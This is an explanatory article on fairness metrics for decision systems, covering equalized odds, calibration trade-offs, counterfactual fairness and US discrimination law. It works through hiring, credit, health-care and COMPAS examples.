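# What equalized odds and counterfactual fairness can miss when detecting discrimination

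## What fairness metrics compare, and what it means for data to be symmetric

Fairness metrics are numerical tests of whether a decision system treats groups of people differently. Computer scientists devised most of them for software that learns from past cases and then scores job applicants, borrowers or prisoners up for parole, but they apply equally well to a human manager's decisions. Two of the best known are equalized odds, which compares how often the system errs in each group, and counterfactual fairness, which compares the decision a person received with the one they would have received as a member of another group.

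Work on such tests has mostly assumed that discrimination starts from some difference between groups. Kamp and Fish (2024), in *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, list the causes usually given: one group is less qualified on average, has fewer members in the training data, or is classified less accurately. But game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, provides cases where groups that start out identical end up with different outcomes. This could not happen if such differences were the only cause of discrimination. How much these cases prove depends on what "identical" means and what the tests compare.

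### An example with two hundred applicants

Suppose 200 people apply to a firm, 100 from group a and 100 from group b. The groups might be men and women, or two racial groups. Group membership is the sensitive attribute, written A. The features, X, are everything else the firm observes, such as a test score, years of experience, and the wording of a CV. The label, Y, is 1 if the applicant is actually qualified and 0 otherwise. The decision, Ŷ, is 1 if the firm hires the applicant and 0 otherwise. A classifier is any rule that turns features into a decision.

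The notation separates A from X, but in real data X usually contains information about A. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of web browsing in the textbook chapter *Classification*. When they wrote it, visiting pinterest.com had only a small correlation with being female in the United States, but many such weak signals in a browsing history can together reveal gender quite accurately. Deleting A therefore achieves little, because a classifier can reconstruct it from the remaining data. Measuring how each group fares also requires a record of A.

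The counts go into a confusion matrix, a table that crosses the label with the decision:

| | Group a, hired | Group a, rejected | Group b, hired | Group b, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified (Y = 1) | 40 | 10 | 24 | 6 |
| Not qualified (Y = 0) | 10 | 40 | 14 | 56 |

Four quantities follow from it.

| Quantity | Calculation | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | qualified ÷ all applicants | 50/100 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% |
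| True positive rate | qualified hires ÷ all qualified | 40/50 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% |
| False positive rate | unqualified hires ÷ all unqualified | 10/50 = 20% | 14/70 = 20% |
| Selection rate | all hires ÷ all applicants | 50/100 = 50% | 38/100 = 38% |

The denominator of the false positive rate is the number of unqualified people (70 in group b). People often confuse it with the number of people the firm hired (38).

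Demographic parity is the requirement that the selection rates be equal. Here they differ by 12 percentage points, and that difference is the demographic parity gap. It is possible to work out where the 12 points come from, because the selection rate is a weighted average of the two rates above it:

selection rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

For group b this gives 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. The true and false positive rates are the same in both groups, so the gap of (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.12 comes entirely from the difference in base rates. If 40 people in each group had been qualified, the firm would have hired 44 from each.

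All of this assumes that the labels in the data are true, as Roth and Morgenstern state explicitly in their chapter on fairness. But a real firm seldom finds out whether the people it turned away could have done the job. The calculation also treats the population as fixed. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that in the standard set-up, nothing anyone does on the basis of X can influence Y, although in practice predictions often change the outcomes they predict. For example, a student whom a school flags as likely to drop out may get extra teaching and stay.

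### When a disparity is discrimination

The 12-point gap is an outcome disparity, a numerical difference. Calling it discrimination implies that something wrong produced it. The term also applies only to socially salient categories that have served as grounds for unjustified and systematic mistreatment, so a 12-point gap between applicants born on odd and even days would not be discrimination.

A disparity can arise without discrimination. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes rankings that correlate with gender only because gender correlates with a legitimate requirement, such as education, and shows that in small groups standard metrics often flag what is essentially noise. With ten applicants per group, one extra hire changes a group's selection rate by ten percentage points. Discrimination can also occur without a disparity in selection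 rates. A model can favour a group on one feature and penalize it on another, so that the two biases cancel even though the firm judges the groups by different standards. Philosophers disagree about how much any metric can show about fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, some treat their preferred measure as a necessary condition of fairness, while others, such as the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, regard a difference in error ratios as only a sign of possible unfairness.

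US employment law has separate doctrines for how an employer treats people and for the results. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (in Title 42 of the U.S. Code) forbids it in hiring, pay and conditions of work. The federal court in *SR v. Moore* (2015) equated it with intentional discrimination. A firm that subtracted five points from every test score in group b would be engaging in disparate treatment, whatever its final hiring figures.

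Disparate impact concerns practices that are neutral on their face, such as an aptitude test, but disadvantage one group more than others. The claimant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity, and the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer whose defence succeeds is still liable if it refuses to adopt a suitable alternative that the claimant has identified.

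So the 12-point gap might be enough to start a case under Title VII, but it would not be enough to decide one. The statute does not require employers to give preferential treatment because of a numerical imbalance. It also forbids them to use different cutoff scores for different groups, so the firm could not equalize the selection rates by lowering the pass mark for group b alone.

In June 2026 the Justice Department told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that its disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressed employers to discriminate by race. The law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that this opinion binds only the EEOC, is not a court ruling, and does not change the statute. By October a proposal to rescind the EEOC's decades-old hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review,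 according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

### Two senses of "distributional"

Critics of fairness metrics often call them distributional, a word with two meanings. Fish and Stark (2022) distinguish the two in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*.

In the statistical sense, a metric is distributional if an auditor can compute it from the joint statistics of the data and the decisions, that is, from a spreadsheet with one row per applicant and columns for A, X, Y and Ŷ. Demographic parity and equalized odds qualify, but counterfactual fairness does not, because the spreadsheet doesn't record what would have happened to a member of group b had they belonged to group a. To work that out, the auditor needs a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about which variables influence which.

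The other meaning comes from political philosophy and concerns the distribution of goods such as jobs, loans, wages, and even correct decisions. A metric is distributional in this sense if a system passes it by distributing some good equally. Counterfactual fairness is then distributional like the other metrics, because a system passes it by giving a person and that person's counterfactual double the same decision. From here on, "distributional" has this second meaning.

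The second meaning matters because Fish and Stark object that every metric it covers will pass a system that treats everyone equally badly. Suppose the firm in the example rejects all 200 applicants. Every selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate is zero in both groups, and no applicant would have fared differently as a member of the other group, so demographic parity, equalized odds and counterfactual fairness all hold. In this extreme case, one could reasonably reply that a firm that hires nobody has wronged nobody. Fish and Stark's own example of a worker whom the whole market underpays is harder to dismiss. They judge it by relational equality, a standard they take from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. On that view, equality means that people stand as equals to one another, and equal shares of goods are only part of it.

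### The usual asymmetries, and data without them

Researchers usually trace a disparity to one of six kinds of asymmetry. The most obvious is a difference in skill. In the confusion matrix above, the whole gap arose because group a had 50 qualified people and group b had 30. Such a difference can be real and still result from past injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of lending, where accurate figures on income and wealth lower the average Black applicant's score, and those figures may be low because of past discrimination.

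The labels may also be biased, in which case the 30 is wrong. For example, former employers might call a woman unreliable after absences they would overlook in a man. A firm that learns from their references will pick up the same bias.

Sometimes a system works badly for a group because it has too little data on that group. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that facial recognition systems did especially badly on darker-skinned women, and blamed training sets with too few women and too few darker-skinned people. Matching the sample to the population does not necessarily help, since a small minority may still have too few examples for the system to learn from.

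Noisier measurement differs from biased labels because the errors need not be systematically too high or too low. A reference from an employer the firm knows well is more informative than one from an unfamiliar company, so if group b's references come mostly from unfamiliar companies, the firm has less precise information about group b.

Prejudice does not require any difference between the groups. Economists call it taste-based discrimination. The employer dislikes hiring from one group, and economists model this as a lower payoff to the firm when it does. The last item on the list is unequal costs. Looking for work or waiting for it may cost members of one group more, or they may have less bargaining power for some other reason fixed in advance. Kamp and Fish observe that earlier models of wage bargaining that produced disparities had generally assumed some difference of this sort.

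Data are symmetric when the groups have the same distribution of skill, equally accurate labels, equal numbers of examples, equally precise measurements, the same costs and the same bargaining position, and no decision-maker prefers one group to the other. Kamp and Fish use a closely related condition, "a priori resource-symmetric", which means that the agents in their market have no differences that come from outside the model.

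"A priori" means that symmetry describes the starting point. The groups may become different afterwards, for instance if members of group b come to expect rejection and stop investing in their skills. Symmetry also allows group membership to be visible. If nobody in the market could tell the groups apart, their outcomes could differ only by chance.

Probably no real labour market has ever met this condition, and Fish and Stark concede that it would be extremely hard to find a natural experiment in which two candidates differed only in what they and the firm believed about their prospects. But the condition serves as a control, because if a disparity appears in a model with symmetric data, none of the six asymmetries can have caused it.

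### Surplus, outside option and equilibrium

A confusion matrix records yes-or-no decisions, but hiring also involves a wage and two parties who respond to each other. Fish and Stark model this with one firm and one candidate.

The firm offers a wage w. If the candidate accepts, the candidate gains w − 1 and the firm gains 2 − w. At a wage of 1.5, for example, each gains 0.5. The two gains always add up to 1. This total benefit of the hire is called the surplus, and the wage only determines how the candidate and the firm split it. Fish and Stark measure skill by this surplus, so two candidates who would generate the same surplus are equally good hires.

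Each party's outside option is what it would get from the rest of the market if the candidate refused. If other firms would pay this candidate 1.5 and the firm could fill the post with someone else at 1.5, each outside option is worth 0.5.

Now suppose the firm offers 1.5 and the candidate plans to accept 1.5 or more and refuse anything less. The firm would pay more than it needs to if it raised the offer, and if it offered less, the candidate would leave and it would pay 1.5 to somebody else. The candidate would get no more by refusing. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and a set of strategies with that property is called a Nash equilibrium.

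The division of the surplus depends on the going wage elsewhere. If that wage is 1.2, then by the same reasoning 1.2 is an equilibrium offer, and the candidate gains 0.2 while the firm gains 0.8. The surplus is still 1 and the candidate is equally skilled. A confusion matrix that recorded only hiring would be the same in both cases, with one qualified applicant and one hire.

An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily just. An unequal division can last indefinitely if nobody can improve their own position by departing from it. The wage elsewhere was given in this example, but in a whole market it is what other firms offer, and those firms are making the same calculation about the same candidate.

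## Equalized odds: how it is computed and what it takes for granted

An audit for equalized odds does not use wages. It needs three facts about each applicant: group, label and decision. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define the criterion as follows: a decision Ŷ satisfies equalized odds if Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y. In other words, for someone who already knows whether an applicant is qualified, learning the applicant's group gives no further information about whether the firm will hire them. For yes-or-no decisions and two groups, this means

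Equalized odds requires that P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y) for both y = 1 and y = 0.

The equation requires equal true positive rates across groups when y = 1 and equal false positive rates when y = 0. The firm with 200 applicants passes, since it hires 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified applicants in each group.

Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement that keeps only the equation for y = 1. If the firm had hired 7 of the 70 unqualified people in group b instead of 14, its false positive rates would have been 20% in group a and 10% in group b. It would then have failed equalized odds but still satisfied equal opportunity.

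Hardt and colleagues offered both criteria as replacements for demographic parity, to which they had two objections. First, a firm can satisfy demographic parity by hiring qualified people from group a and unqualified people from group b, as long as it hires the same percentage of each group. This can happen without ill intent if the firm has little data on group b. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier when base rates differ between groups. A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group.

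"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" calls tests of this kind oblivious, meaning that the result depends only on the joint statistics of A, Y and the decision or score. An auditor can run them without seeing the features or knowing how the classifier works, which is useful because companies often keep their scoring formulas secret.

### Adjusting a classifier after training

A firm whose classifier fails the test does not have to train a new one. It can change what it does with the output. Suppose that half the applicants in each group are qualified, and that the classifier has true and false positive rates of 80% and 20% in group a but 70% and 30% in group b. If the firm has only the classifier's yes or no to go on, it cannot reduce the number of mistakes in group b. It can, however, make more mistakes in group a. It hires a random five-sixths of the group a applicants whom the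 classifier accepts, and a random sixth of those whom it rejects:

true positive rate = 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7

false positive rate = 0.2 × 5/6 + 0.8 × 1/6 = 0.3

Both groups now have the same rates. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the firm cannot do better with this classifier under equalized odds. In general, the firm has to choose four hiring probabilities, one for each combination of group and classifier output. Hardt and colleagues show that finding the best values is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that is easy to solve.

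A numerical score gives the firm more options. For each group, every possible pass mark produces a true positive rate and a false positive rate, and these pairs form the group's ROC curve. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same pair of rates. If their curves meet only at the ends, where the firm hires everyone or no one, a single pass mark per group is not enough. The firm then uses two pass marks for at least one group. It hires everyone above the higher mark, rejects everyone below the lower one, and draws lots for those in between. At any false positive rate, the highest true positive rate the firm can achieve is that of the group for which the score works worst. Equal opportunity needs only one pass mark per group and no lottery.

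Equalized odds is hard to satisfy without making some decisions at random. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove that a rule which always gives the same decision for the same input can satisfy it only under restrictive conditions on the data. So two applicants from the same group with the same score may get different decisions by chance, which is awkward to explain to the one who is rejected. In US hiring, using separate pass marks for each group would also conflict with Title VII's ban on different cutoff scores.

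### The credit score study

Hardt and colleagues worked out what these rules would cost a lender. They studied FICO scores, a common US measure of creditworthiness, using 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003. The sensitive attribute was race, recorded as Asian, white, Hispanic or Black. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

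Their imaginary lender makes money on a loan if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, which is the non-default rate at the common cutoff score of 620. Lending to a defaulter therefore costs the lender about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as turning away a borrower who would have repaid.

| Rule | What the lender does | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Sets the most profitable cutoff for each race | 100% |
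| Race-blind | Uses one cutoff for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Accepts the same share of non-defaulters in each race | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Accepts the same share of non-defaulters, and the same share of defaulters, in each race | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Accepts the same share of all applicants in each race | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule costs almost nothing, but it fails both new criteria because, among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Demographic parity reversed that gap, making Black people in this group more likely to qualify.

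Equalized odds costs the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predict default best for white applicants, and the lender isn't allowed to use that extra accuracy. The lender has to classify every group as poorly as the one that is hardest to classify. As a result, even non-defaulters of every race find it slightly harder to get a loan.

Hardt and colleagues defend this cost by arguing that it falls on the lender, who can pay for better data, while a badly classified applicant can do nothing. In their view, the rule gives the lender a reason to improve its predictions for every group. That is plausible, but the study did not test it, because the scores and applicants were fixed and the lender could only move its cutoffs.

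### Two causal stories with the same statistics

In the same paper, Hardt and colleagues show a limit of oblivious tests. They describe two situations that most people would judge differently, and choose the numbers so that the statistics are identical in both.

In both, a lender wants to predict repayment. A and Y each take the values 1 and −1, and half the applicants are in each group. About 88% of the group with A = 1 repay, compared with 12% of the other group.

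In the first case, the ancestry case, the lender has a financial record X₂, which equals Y plus random noise and is connected to A only through Y. It also has a feature X₁, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession, which equals A in this example. Because the groups repay at different rates, the most accurate score is X₁ + X₂, and by using it the lender profiles people by descent.

In the income case, the lender has one feature, income (X₃), which is higher on average in the group with A = 1. Repayment depends only on income, so among people with the same income, both groups repay equally often. The most accurate score is X₃ by itself, and using it does not look like discrimination in any direct sense.

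Both scores fail equalized odds, and subtracting A from either score makes it pass. In the ancestry case, the subtraction ends unequal treatment by removing the profiling and leaving only the financial record. In the income case, it introduces unequal treatment, because it lowers the scores of people in the richer group and raises the scores of people in the poorer group who have the same income.

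Hardt and colleagues prove that the joint distribution of the label, the group, the original score and the corrected score is the same in both cases. Any oblivious test must therefore give the same result in both. Access to the features hardly helps, because someone with all three columns would find that X₃ = X₁ + X₂, which is consistent with both cases. To tell the cases apart, an auditor has to know what the features mean or make assumptions about which variables influence which, as in a causal model.

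"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" concludes that neither passing nor failing the equalized odds test proves whether a model is fair. It recommends using the test to find possible problems that need further investigation. Many later users have given the metric a larger role than this. The difference matters for disparities that start from symmetric data, because they also have causes in how the data were produced.

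### Whether the label measures the right thing

The ancestry and income cases assume perfect data. In practice, equalized odds also depends on four assumptions: the label is valid, the auditor has a label for everyone, people do not change in response to the decisions, and the decision under audit is the one that matters.

The first assumption is the best known. Equalized odds compares people who have the same label, and Tang and Zhang point out that this makes sense only if the recorded label is itself unbiased. US health care provides a well-documented example of a bad label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The goal was to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's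 care would cost.

The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of risk scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the same level of health, the health system spent about $1,800 less per year on a Black patient, so the algorithm gave low scores to Black patients who were quite ill. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

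To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation in which they replaced the healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Training a new algorithm on a different label had a smaller effect. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when they trained the algorithm to predict cost and 26.7% Black when they trained it to predict active chronic conditions. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, give 46.5% as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but that figure comes from the simulation.

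Obermeyer and colleagues did not test for equalized odds. If an auditor did so with high cost as the label, a seriously ill patient whose care had cost little would have Y = 0, and leaving that patient out of the program would count as a correct decision. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue more generally that an audit can certify an unequal policy if it begins after the institution has chosen its objective.

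### Worldviews

If the label may be biased, the choice of metric depends on how biased one thinks it is. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) makes this argument precise by separating the label from the construct, which is what the decision-maker wants to know. In sentencing, the construct might be whether a person will commit another crime, while the label records only whether the police arrest them again.

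The construct usually can't be observed, so people have to make assumptions about it. Yeom and Tschantz take two such assumptions, or worldviews, from earlier work by Sorelle Friedler and colleagues. Under "What You See Is What You Get", the label equals the construct. Under "We're All Equal", the construct has the same distribution in every group, and any gap between groups in the labels is an error.

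They then say that a system amplifies disparity if the gap between the groups' selection rates is larger than the gap in the construct. Whether the firm amplifies disparity among the 200 applicants therefore depends on the worldview. The labels have a gap of 20 percentage points (50% qualified against 30%), and the selection rates have a gap of 12. If the labels are correct, the gap in the construct is also 20 points, so the firm does not amplify disparity. The same is true of any system that satisfies equalized odds with correct labels, because its selection gap is the label gap multiplied by the difference between its true and false positive rates, and that difference cannot exceed 1.

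But suppose the groups are equally qualified and the records understate group b's qualifications. The true gap is then zero and the whole 12 points is amplification, even though the firm still passes equalized odds. Under this worldview, only demographic parity rules out amplification.

If the worldview is wrong and the 20-point gap is real, a system that satisfies demographic parity can be at most 90% accurate, averaged over the two groups.

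Yeom and Tschantz think neither extreme is likely to hold in practice, and propose a compromise. Let α be the fraction of the label gap that is real. A system passes their test if its selection gap is at most α times the label gap. The firm passes if at least 60% of the recorded difference in qualifications is real (α ≥ 0.6). Nobody can determine α from the data, so the test makes the disagreement explicit but doesn't settle it.

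Avoiding amplification is also not enough for fairness, as they acknowledge. Suppose two groups are each half qualified, and a firm hires all the qualified people in group a and all the unqualified people in group b. The selection rates are equal, so there is no amplification, but the firm violates equalized odds because it is right about everyone in group a and wrong about everyone in group b.

With symmetric data, the labels are accurate and the groups are equally qualified, so both worldviews are true and there is no need to choose between them.

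### The other three assumptions

An auditor also needs labels for the people the firm rejected. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) consider objective labels realistic for loans, where records show whether borrowers paid on time. They think such labels may be unrealistic where the data come from past human decisions, such as hiring.

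Tang and Zhang explicitly leave the future influence of predictions, including people's reactions to the decisions, out of their analysis. Suppose the firm's decisions discourage people in group b from training, so that the next year only 20 of 100 are qualified instead of 30. If the firm still hires 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified, it passes again, because the audit takes each year's labels as given, regardless of what produced them. Yet the firm's selection rate for group b has fallen from 38% to 32%.

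Finally, the decision that the auditor examines may not be the one that affects people. Yeom and Tschantz note that they analyse only the model's output, although judges and admissions officers often make the final decision. With the health-care algorithm, for example, the hospital referred patients who scored above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, close to the 18.3% that Obermeyer and colleagues obtained by picking patients at random within each band of risk scores. Had the doctors picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band, the figure would have been 26.9%. The doctors' judgment changed the result only slightly, but an auditor would not have known that from the scores.

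### The conflict with calibration

Even when all four assumptions hold, equalized odds can conflict with another reasonable requirement, calibration within groups. A score is calibrated within groups if, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group have a positive label, and likewise for every other score. For a yes-or-no decision, the corresponding requirement is predictive parity, which means the positive predictive value (the share of hired people who are qualified) is the same in each group.

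The firm that passed equalized odds fails predictive parity. Of its 50 hires from group a, 40 (80%) are qualified, compared with 24 of its 38 hires (63%) from group b. An employer who noticed this would have a reason to trust hires from group b less.

The firm could fix this by being stricter with unqualified applicants from group b. If it still hires 24 qualified people from that group, it can hire only 6 unqualified ones to reach a positive predictive value of 80%. But its false positive rate in group b is then 6/70, or about 9%, compared with 20% in group a, so it no longer satisfies equalized odds.

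Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this trade-off:

false positive rate = base rate/(1 − base rate) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

where PPV is the positive predictive value. It follows directly from the definitions of the four quantities. If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

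The equation explains a dispute about COMPAS, a tool Northpointe sold to US courts to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Here the positive label, reoffending, is the bad outcome. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to get a low-risk rating. Northpointe replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, and other researchers showed that it was calibrated.

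ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about the numbers. Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, a tool with equal positive predictive values and equal true positive rates would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, so no cutoff could have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe.

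Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a more general version for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider calibration within groups and two balance conditions, which require the average score to be the same across groups among people with a positive label and also among people with a negative label. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, and they can hold approximately only if the data are close to one of these two cases. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgment.

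Two papers from January 2026 restate such conflicts as equations that also cover partial violations. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, start from a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. They show that

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

Imbalance is a weighted sum of the gaps in average score between people of different groups who have the same label. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the gaps in actual outcomes between people of different groups who have the same score. The difference in group share is one group's share of the people with a positive label minus its share of the people with a negative label.

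One can turn the hiring decision for the 200 applicants into a score by giving each hire the share of hires who are qualified, and each rejected applicant the share of rejected applicants who are qualified. The score's mean squared error is 0.156. Group b makes up 37.5% of the qualified applicants and 58.3% of the unqualified, a difference of −0.208, so the right-hand side is about −0.032. All of this is miscalibration, because the error rates are equal. The firm could shift some of it into imbalance, but it can shrink the total only by predicting more accurately. In tests on the COMPAS data, Elzayn and Goldin found that methods for reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and to raise the total.

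Bargh and colleagues treat the conflict between equalized odds and demographic parity. If a system satisfies equalized odds, it also satisfies demographic parity only when

(difference in base rates) × (true positive rate − false positive rate) = 0

The left-hand side is the formula for the 12-point gap in the hiring example. It is zero if the base rates are equal or if the system accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often, in which case the system is no better than a lottery. In their hypothetical mortgage example, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay on time. A bank that accepts 30% of everyone regardless of repayment meets both criteria. A more useful classifier, which accepts 70% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, accepts 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young ones.

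### When base rates are equal

Each of these conflicts depends on a difference in base rates. With 40 qualified people in each group, the firm would have hired 44 from each, 32 of them qualified. The positive predictive value would have been 73% in both groups, so demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity would all have held.

Equal base rates make the criteria compatible, but they do not guarantee that a system meets them. A firm that hired 36 of the 40 qualified people in group a and 24 of the 40 in group b would fail equalized odds, and an auditor would see it at once. Meeting all the criteria can also be trivial. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when base rates are equal, giving everybody the same score satisfies their three conditions. Equal base rates also make the total in Elzayn and Goldin's equation zero, but that total is a sum of positive and negative terms,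 so violations in opposite directions can still cancel out.

Symmetric data always have equal base rates, so the best-known conflicts between the metrics disappear, and the dispute over worldviews has no practical consequence. Even then, the firm could pay its hires from group a 1.5 and those from group b 1.2 without changing any rate that the metrics compare.

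## Counterfactual fairness: how it is computed and what it takes for granted

Counterfactual fairness starts from a causal model, which is one way to separate the ancestry case from the income case. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if that person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. This causal idea already existed outside computer science. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), it underlies US discrimination law and experiments in which researchers send employers paired applications.

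### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of observable variables, background variables and equations. The observable variables are the ones in the data, such as group membership A and a test score X. The background variables, written U, are hidden factors that none of the observable variables cause. Each equation gives the value of one observable variable in terms of its causes. Drawing an arrow from every cause to its effects produces the causal graph. Kusner and colleagues assume that this graph has no loops, so no variable can cause itself, even indirectly.

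These equations work in one direction. If X = U − 10A, changing the group A would change the score X, but not the reverse. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value, such as A = 0, and leaves the others unchanged.

In this notation, a decision Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ with A set to a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ | X = x, A = a)

for every possible decision, every other group a′, and every combination of features x and group a. Both sides condition on the person's real features and real group, because these are the evidence about the person's hidden factors. The features themselves may change in the counterfactual if they depend on A.

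### A worked example

Suppose A is 0 for group a and 1 for group b. A firm's hiring test contains questions about things that people in group b had less chance to learn, and this costs each of them 10 points. So X = U − 10A, where U is ability measured in points. The firm hires everyone who scores at least 70, and an applicant from group b scores 65. Kusner and colleagues compute the counterfactual in three steps, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

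1. Abduction: infer the hidden factors from the evidence. Since 65 = U − 10, this applicant has U = 75.
2. Action: change the attribute, here to A = 0.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on it. The score becomes 75 − 0 = 75, and the firm hires the applicant.

The firm rejected an applicant it would have hired had they been in group a, so its rule fails counterfactual fairness even though it does not use A. Comparing this applicant with a real person from group a who also scored 65 would not have revealed the problem, because the firm rejected both. But the person from group a has an ability of 65, while the applicant from group b has an ability of 75.

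The firm can satisfy counterfactual fairness by adding 10 points to every score from group b. The applicant then has 75 points both in reality and in the counterfactual. But this amounts to a pass mark of 60 for group b and 70 for the other group, which Title VII forbids.

Kusner and colleagues give a similar example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges careful drivers of that race. If the relationships are linear, an ordinary regression on colour and race together corrects for this, because including race isolates the part of a person's preference for red that comes from aggressiveness. The same kind of regression is not counterfactually fair in a second example, where neighbourhood depends on race and also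 affects arrests because the police patrol some areas more heavily.

In the hiring example, the score and the group determine U exactly. Usually the observed data don't, so the first step gives a probability for each possible value of U. The test requires each decision to be equally probable in the real and the counterfactual case.

### What a fair predictor may use

A predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that A does not affect, directly or indirectly. Kusner and colleagues prove this and describe three ways of finding such variables, each requiring stronger assumptions than the last. At level 1, the analyst uses only observed features that A does not affect, and there may be few or none. At level 2, the analyst assumes that certain hidden factors exist and estimates them from the data. At level 3, the analyst assumes that each feature is the sum of a part that depends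 on A and an error term, and uses the error terms.

The protected attribute A may also affect the label, so a perfect classifier can fail counterfactual fairness, although it always satisfies equalized odds. Suppose prejudiced employers turn down a qualified person, who then has no income and would default on a loan. The employers' prejudice then leads a lender that predicts default perfectly to refuse the loan. Kusner and colleagues conclude that when A affects the label, the lender should predict only the part of the label that A did not cause.

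Silva, one of those authors, later asked in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) whether a loan helps such applicants if their risk of default is real and they end up struggling with debt. Silva answers that a higher risk does not make failure certain, and that society could share the cost, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks. A lender acting alone can't arrange this cost-sharing.

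### The law-school study

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They wanted to predict students' average first-year grade from their race, sex, entrance exam (LSAT) score and earlier grade-point average (GPA). They believed that race and sex affected LSAT score, GPA and first-year grade, so none of the four predictors could be used at level 1.

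Their level 2 model contains a hidden factor, "knowledge", that is independent of race and sex and influences GPA, LSAT score and first-year grade. They estimated each student's knowledge and predicted the first-year grade from it. For level 3, they predicted GPA and LSAT score from race and sex, then used what was left over (the residuals) to predict the first-year grade. They trained each predictor on 80% of the students and tested it on the rest.

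| Predictor | Information used | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Level 3 | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The two fair predictors had errors 5% to 6% larger than the full predictor's. To check the two ordinary predictors, Kusner and colleagues treated the level 2 model as true and generated data from it, first with students' real race and sex and then with these changed. Changing race shifted the full predictor's predictions and, to a lesser extent, the unaware predictor's. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had almost no effect on GPA or LSAT in the fitted model.

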